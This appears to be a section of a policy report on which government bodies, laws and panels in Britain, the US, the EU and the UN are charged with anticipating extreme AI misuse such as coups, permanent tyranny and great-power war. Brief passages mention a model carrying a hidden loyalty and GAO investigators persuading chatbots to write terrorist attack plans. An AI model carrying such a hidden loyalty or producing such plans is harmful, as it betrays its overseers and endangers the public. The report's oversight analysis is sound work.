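Britain's AI Security Institute, which calls itself the largest government team working on AI safety and security, chooses its work differently. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, it considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI especially worsens the risk, and whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to work on solutions.

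The institute has chosen six areas: cyber misuse, science that people could use for good or harm, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, AI's effects on society, and human influence, including manipulation and deception. Unlike OpenAI's criteria, the factors it uses to choose areas don't require a reliable test before research begins. The institute also covers misuse that escalates out of control, so its work includes agents released on purpose.

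Its methods would suit some of the extreme scenarios. For autonomous systems, it uses fault trees, a technique from the nuclear and aviation industries in which analysts start with a disaster and work back through the failures that could produce it. Analysts have the technical means to do the same for an AI-enabled coup, so the likely obstacle is the third factor. A government-backed body is well placed to test hacking tools with the intelligence agencies, but it would be hard for it to ask whether the prime minister could misuse them.

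The institute shares its findings with ministers and works with AI companies to fix weaknesses in their models. Its research agenda describes it as an independent technical partner to the companies and doesn't claim any power to stop a release. The institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because they are sensitive, and the agenda leaves out all detail on dual-use science.

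This secrecy is reasonable for work on pathogens, but it means the public can't tell whether the institute has looked at coups and judged them unlikely, is studying them privately, or has never considered them. The institute could say which of these is true without helping an attacker.

### What Washington has assigned

In the United States, the broadest legal duty to look for extreme dangers comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The original Senate bill would have required the president to set up a committee from several agencies, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Under the final law, according to the US Code (2022), the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate an assessment instead. They must work with senior officials from across government, including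 a representative of the president's national security adviser.

RAND carried out the assessment for them (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024) and looked 30 years ahead. That period is far better suited to assessing the risk of permanent tyranny than a two-year window. A danger with a steady 0.1% chance of happening in any two years would get Britain's lowest likelihood score, but it would have about a 1.5% chance of happening within 30 years.

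Congress had asked about six hazards. A post for AEI, a Washington think tank, lists them as AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the coming decade.

A coup or a lasting dictatorship could be classified under "AI", and a great-power war under "nuclear war". But a list of hazards encourages analysts to examine each cause separately, while a coup would depend on the army, the constitution and a political crisis as well as on AI. Congress also gave the work to departments that specialise in emergencies. FEMA has experience feeding people after hurricanes but little reason to study how a president might bypass Congress.

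The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the technical testing. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2025 the department renamed the center, previously the AI Safety Institute, and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" probably excludes the same scenarios as OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable.

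President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October 2026, has a wider remit and less time. Its report is due after 120 days, around 1 February 2027. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting the force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability".

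The final report is also supposed to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter proposes considering whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. Jay Clayton, who chairs the force, has made incident reporting a priority. According to MeriTalk (2026), he told an interviewer that people want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

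Mandatory reporting would improve on the voluntary accord that companies signed in September. It would give officials a record of attacks and near misses, which analysts of extreme AI misuse badly lack. But companies would report incidents only after they happened, and none would report a president's lawful purchase of a million obedient robots.

The force's membership is a bigger problem for anyone worried about coups. It includes the vice president, the defence secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune and Hindustan Times. These people are well placed to study an attack by a foreign state or a criminal gang, but in Forethought's scenarios a coup could come from offices that some of them hold. The force could examine this under its civil liberties remit, but it would have to warn the president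 about his own powers. It also has only 120 days to study a danger that takes years to develop.

In November the Justice Department set up a task force of its own. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will deal with foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud. Prosecutors have powers that the other bodies lack, but this list leaves out American officials while covering almost every other kind of perpetrator.

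American intelligence officials also seem to have a gap in their coverage of manipulation. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), an analysis of the yearly report from the office Clayton now heads, found that the report did not mention AI's role in disinformation or election interference. Britain added democratic interference to its register the same year.

### Europe's code and the state laws

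The European Union gives developers the first duty to anticipate harm. Companies may sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code specifies four systemic risks for the most capable models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers the same four.

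Developers who sign must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from the concentration of power. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to giving a company a legal reason to write a threat model about a coup. However, the developer decides whether such a risk is serious enough to analyse in full. A chief executive who might be the source of the danger would have influence over that decision.

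The European Commission's AI Office can check the developer's work by demanding documents and testing the model. If necessary, it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and the Commission can fine the developer. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, including one the developer overlooked. The panel would be more useful if it included experts on coups and wars as well as on AI.

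The AI Act also restricts some misuse by governments. For example, it bans social scoring by public authorities and limits police use of live facial recognition. But it exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that planned to use AI against its own parliament would probably do so with military systems.

In the United States, two state laws have set up official channels for reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. These summaries matter for insider misuse because a chief executive could misuse a powerful model long before its release. The state's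 attorney general can seek penalties, and the law protects some employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and sets up an office to oversee developers in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department is a financial regulator, with experience supervising powerful companies that would rather not disclose their problems.

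Neither law covers a seizure of power as such. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A state would struggle to police the federal army in any case. But the exclusion covers whatever is lawful at the time, and the early steps of a slow seizure of power might all be lawful.

### What the United Nations can do

The UN's scientific panel on AI summarises research for all member states on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. It publishes an annual report that can inform policy but isn't allowed to prescribe it. The panel can't inspect a company or order a government to do anything.

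The panel is valuable because it is independent of any single government and drawn from many countries, so it can say that leaders might misuse AI without accusing any particular leader. But the General Assembly limited the panel's work to non-military uses, which excludes most of the evidence on AI-driven war and much of the evidence on coups. The Security Council deals with threats to peace, but its five permanent members can veto action, and they include the countries most likely to fight a war with advanced AI.

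### Who must anticipate each scenario

The table matches the extreme scenarios to these mandates. The matches are this report's own interpretation, because most of the bodies have no instructions that name the scenarios.

| Scenario | Who has at least part of the job | What nobody clearly has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | Developers who sign the EU code, under concentration of power; the EU AI Office, which checks their work | A plot by a head of government or an army |
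| Permanent tyranny | The US homeland security department and FEMA, through the 30-year assessment | Whether surveillance or emergency powers could become irreversible |
| Mass manipulation | Britain's AI Security Institute; developers under the EU code; the British register, for interference in democracy | Manipulation by a governing party, or by a company with its government's approval |
| Cascading collapse | British emergency planners; US homeland security; the Super Intelligence Force | A failure that lasts for months in many countries at once |
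| Great-power war | Defence ministries; British home defence planners; the US assessment, for nuclear war | Whether a country's own AI projects could frighten a rival into attacking |

Responsibility is clearest for cascading collapse. The British register includes a national power failure, and in 2026 officials raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to the highest level after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected. But this work is mostly national, and each country's plan may assume that it can get help or equipment from abroad. If a dozen countries planned to import the same spare transformers, each plan could look sound on its own but fail in a shared crisis.

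Governments also spend a great deal on preparing for war. Defence Online reports that Britain plans its largest home defence exercise in decades for 2027, with hundreds of officials practising for hybrid attacks, and is revising classified crisis plans last updated in 2004. Such exercises help officials respond to an enemy, but officials are less likely to learn from them how an enemy sees Britain's own weapons. Yet one of the main ways AI could lead to war is by making a rival fear lasting inferiority.

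Permanent tyranny has the weakest coverage. A 30-year assessment could include it, but nobody has a duty to measure year by year whether a government is getting harder to remove. Emergency planners deal with events, and there may never be a particular day on which someone could declare this danger an emergency.

### When the government is the danger

Almost every body in the table answers to a government that might misuse AI. This arrangement makes sense for attacks from outside, where the government and the public want the same thing. It fails when the government is the likely perpetrator, because it can appoint the investigators, classify their findings and decide whether to renew their budget.

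Legislatures have the best claim to fill the gap. They control spending, can question officials under oath and have a direct interest in not being dissolved. *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reported after the November 2026 elections that Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress. Its author, Novak, expected investigations to begin in January, but he had in mind the companies' dealings with the Trump administration. An opposition party's interest may also fade once it holds the presidency. A useful inquiry would continue to examine who can command military AI, whichever party is in power.

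Most legislators also know little about AI and see few of its secret uses. A committee could make up for this by requiring the defence department to report every year which automated units can use force inside the country, who can give them orders, and how many people would have to agree to change those orders. These are questions about command, so legislators can understand the answers without being able to inspect a neural network.

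Courts are much less suited to anticipating harms. A judge usually has to wait until someone brings a case, and a citizen can't easily sue over a secret model that might one day help a president abuse power. Courts can still force the government to disclose documents, and a ruling on a minor abuse can set a limit before a major one occurs.

Inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from within, have access that courts and many legislators lack. They could compare the official list of people allowed to use a restricted model with the records of who used it. But a president can remove them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 in one night. Their reports would be harder to suppress if the law required them to send each one to Congress and the agency's head at the same time.

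A foreign institute might discover a hidden loyalty in a model that several countries planned to use. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested American models. But it can't see who gives orders to American soldiers, and its own government might stop it from publishing a finding that would offend an ally. A leader implicated by the finding could also dismiss it as foreign interference. The finding would be more persuasive if institutes in several countries agreed on it without all relying on the same company for their information.

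America's Government Accountability Office (GAO) avoids several of these weaknesses. It works for Congress, its head serves for 15 years, and a president acting alone can't dismiss that person. Its investigators recently persuaded four chatbots to write plans for terrorist attacks, and it already audits secret military programmes. It could examine how a president, a general or a contractor might misuse AI, and give Congress the details in private. The GAO can only make recommendations, so it would not stop a coup under way, but anticipating misuse mostly requires access and independence.

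### The case against a dedicated body

Governments could instead create a new agency for extreme AI misuse, but it could duplicate existing work. In the United States, homeland security officials, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the president's science advisers, the Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department already cover parts of the subject. A new agency would also need specialists, who are scarce, and could make it less clear who has to act. It could also give everyone else an excuse to stop thinking about the problem.

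A more serious objection is that the work could be politicised. An agency that looked for signs of an AI-enabled coup would have to study politicians, officers and executives before they had done anything wrong. A president could use it to investigate a rival or to justify taking over a company. A body controlled by the opposition could make routine military purchases look like a conspiracy. It would be hard to write a remit that allowed the agency to catch a real plot without also allowing it to support a false accusation.

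Another weakness of presidential task forces is that a president can abolish them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, according to Hindustan Times. A law would make such a body harder to abolish, but would not by itself make it neutral.

The remaining objection is that work on extreme scenarios takes attention from people whom AI is harming now. The AI Security Institute is exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material, and it would have less time for that if it moved specialists to studying a hypothetical dictatorship. This argument is strong against a large agency but weaker against a small team. The GAO has more than 3,000 employees, so five people working on the misuse of AI by those in power would be fewer than one in 600 of its staff.

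Giving the missing duty to an auditor that answers to the legislature makes more sense, on balance, than building a new agency. The auditor could examine only powers and safeguards, such as who can switch off an automated unit or read the records of a restricted model, and leave the intentions of particular people to prosecutors. That limit would reduce the scope for political accusations. It would also make the findings apply to the next president, so politicians who trusted the current one would still have a reason to read them.
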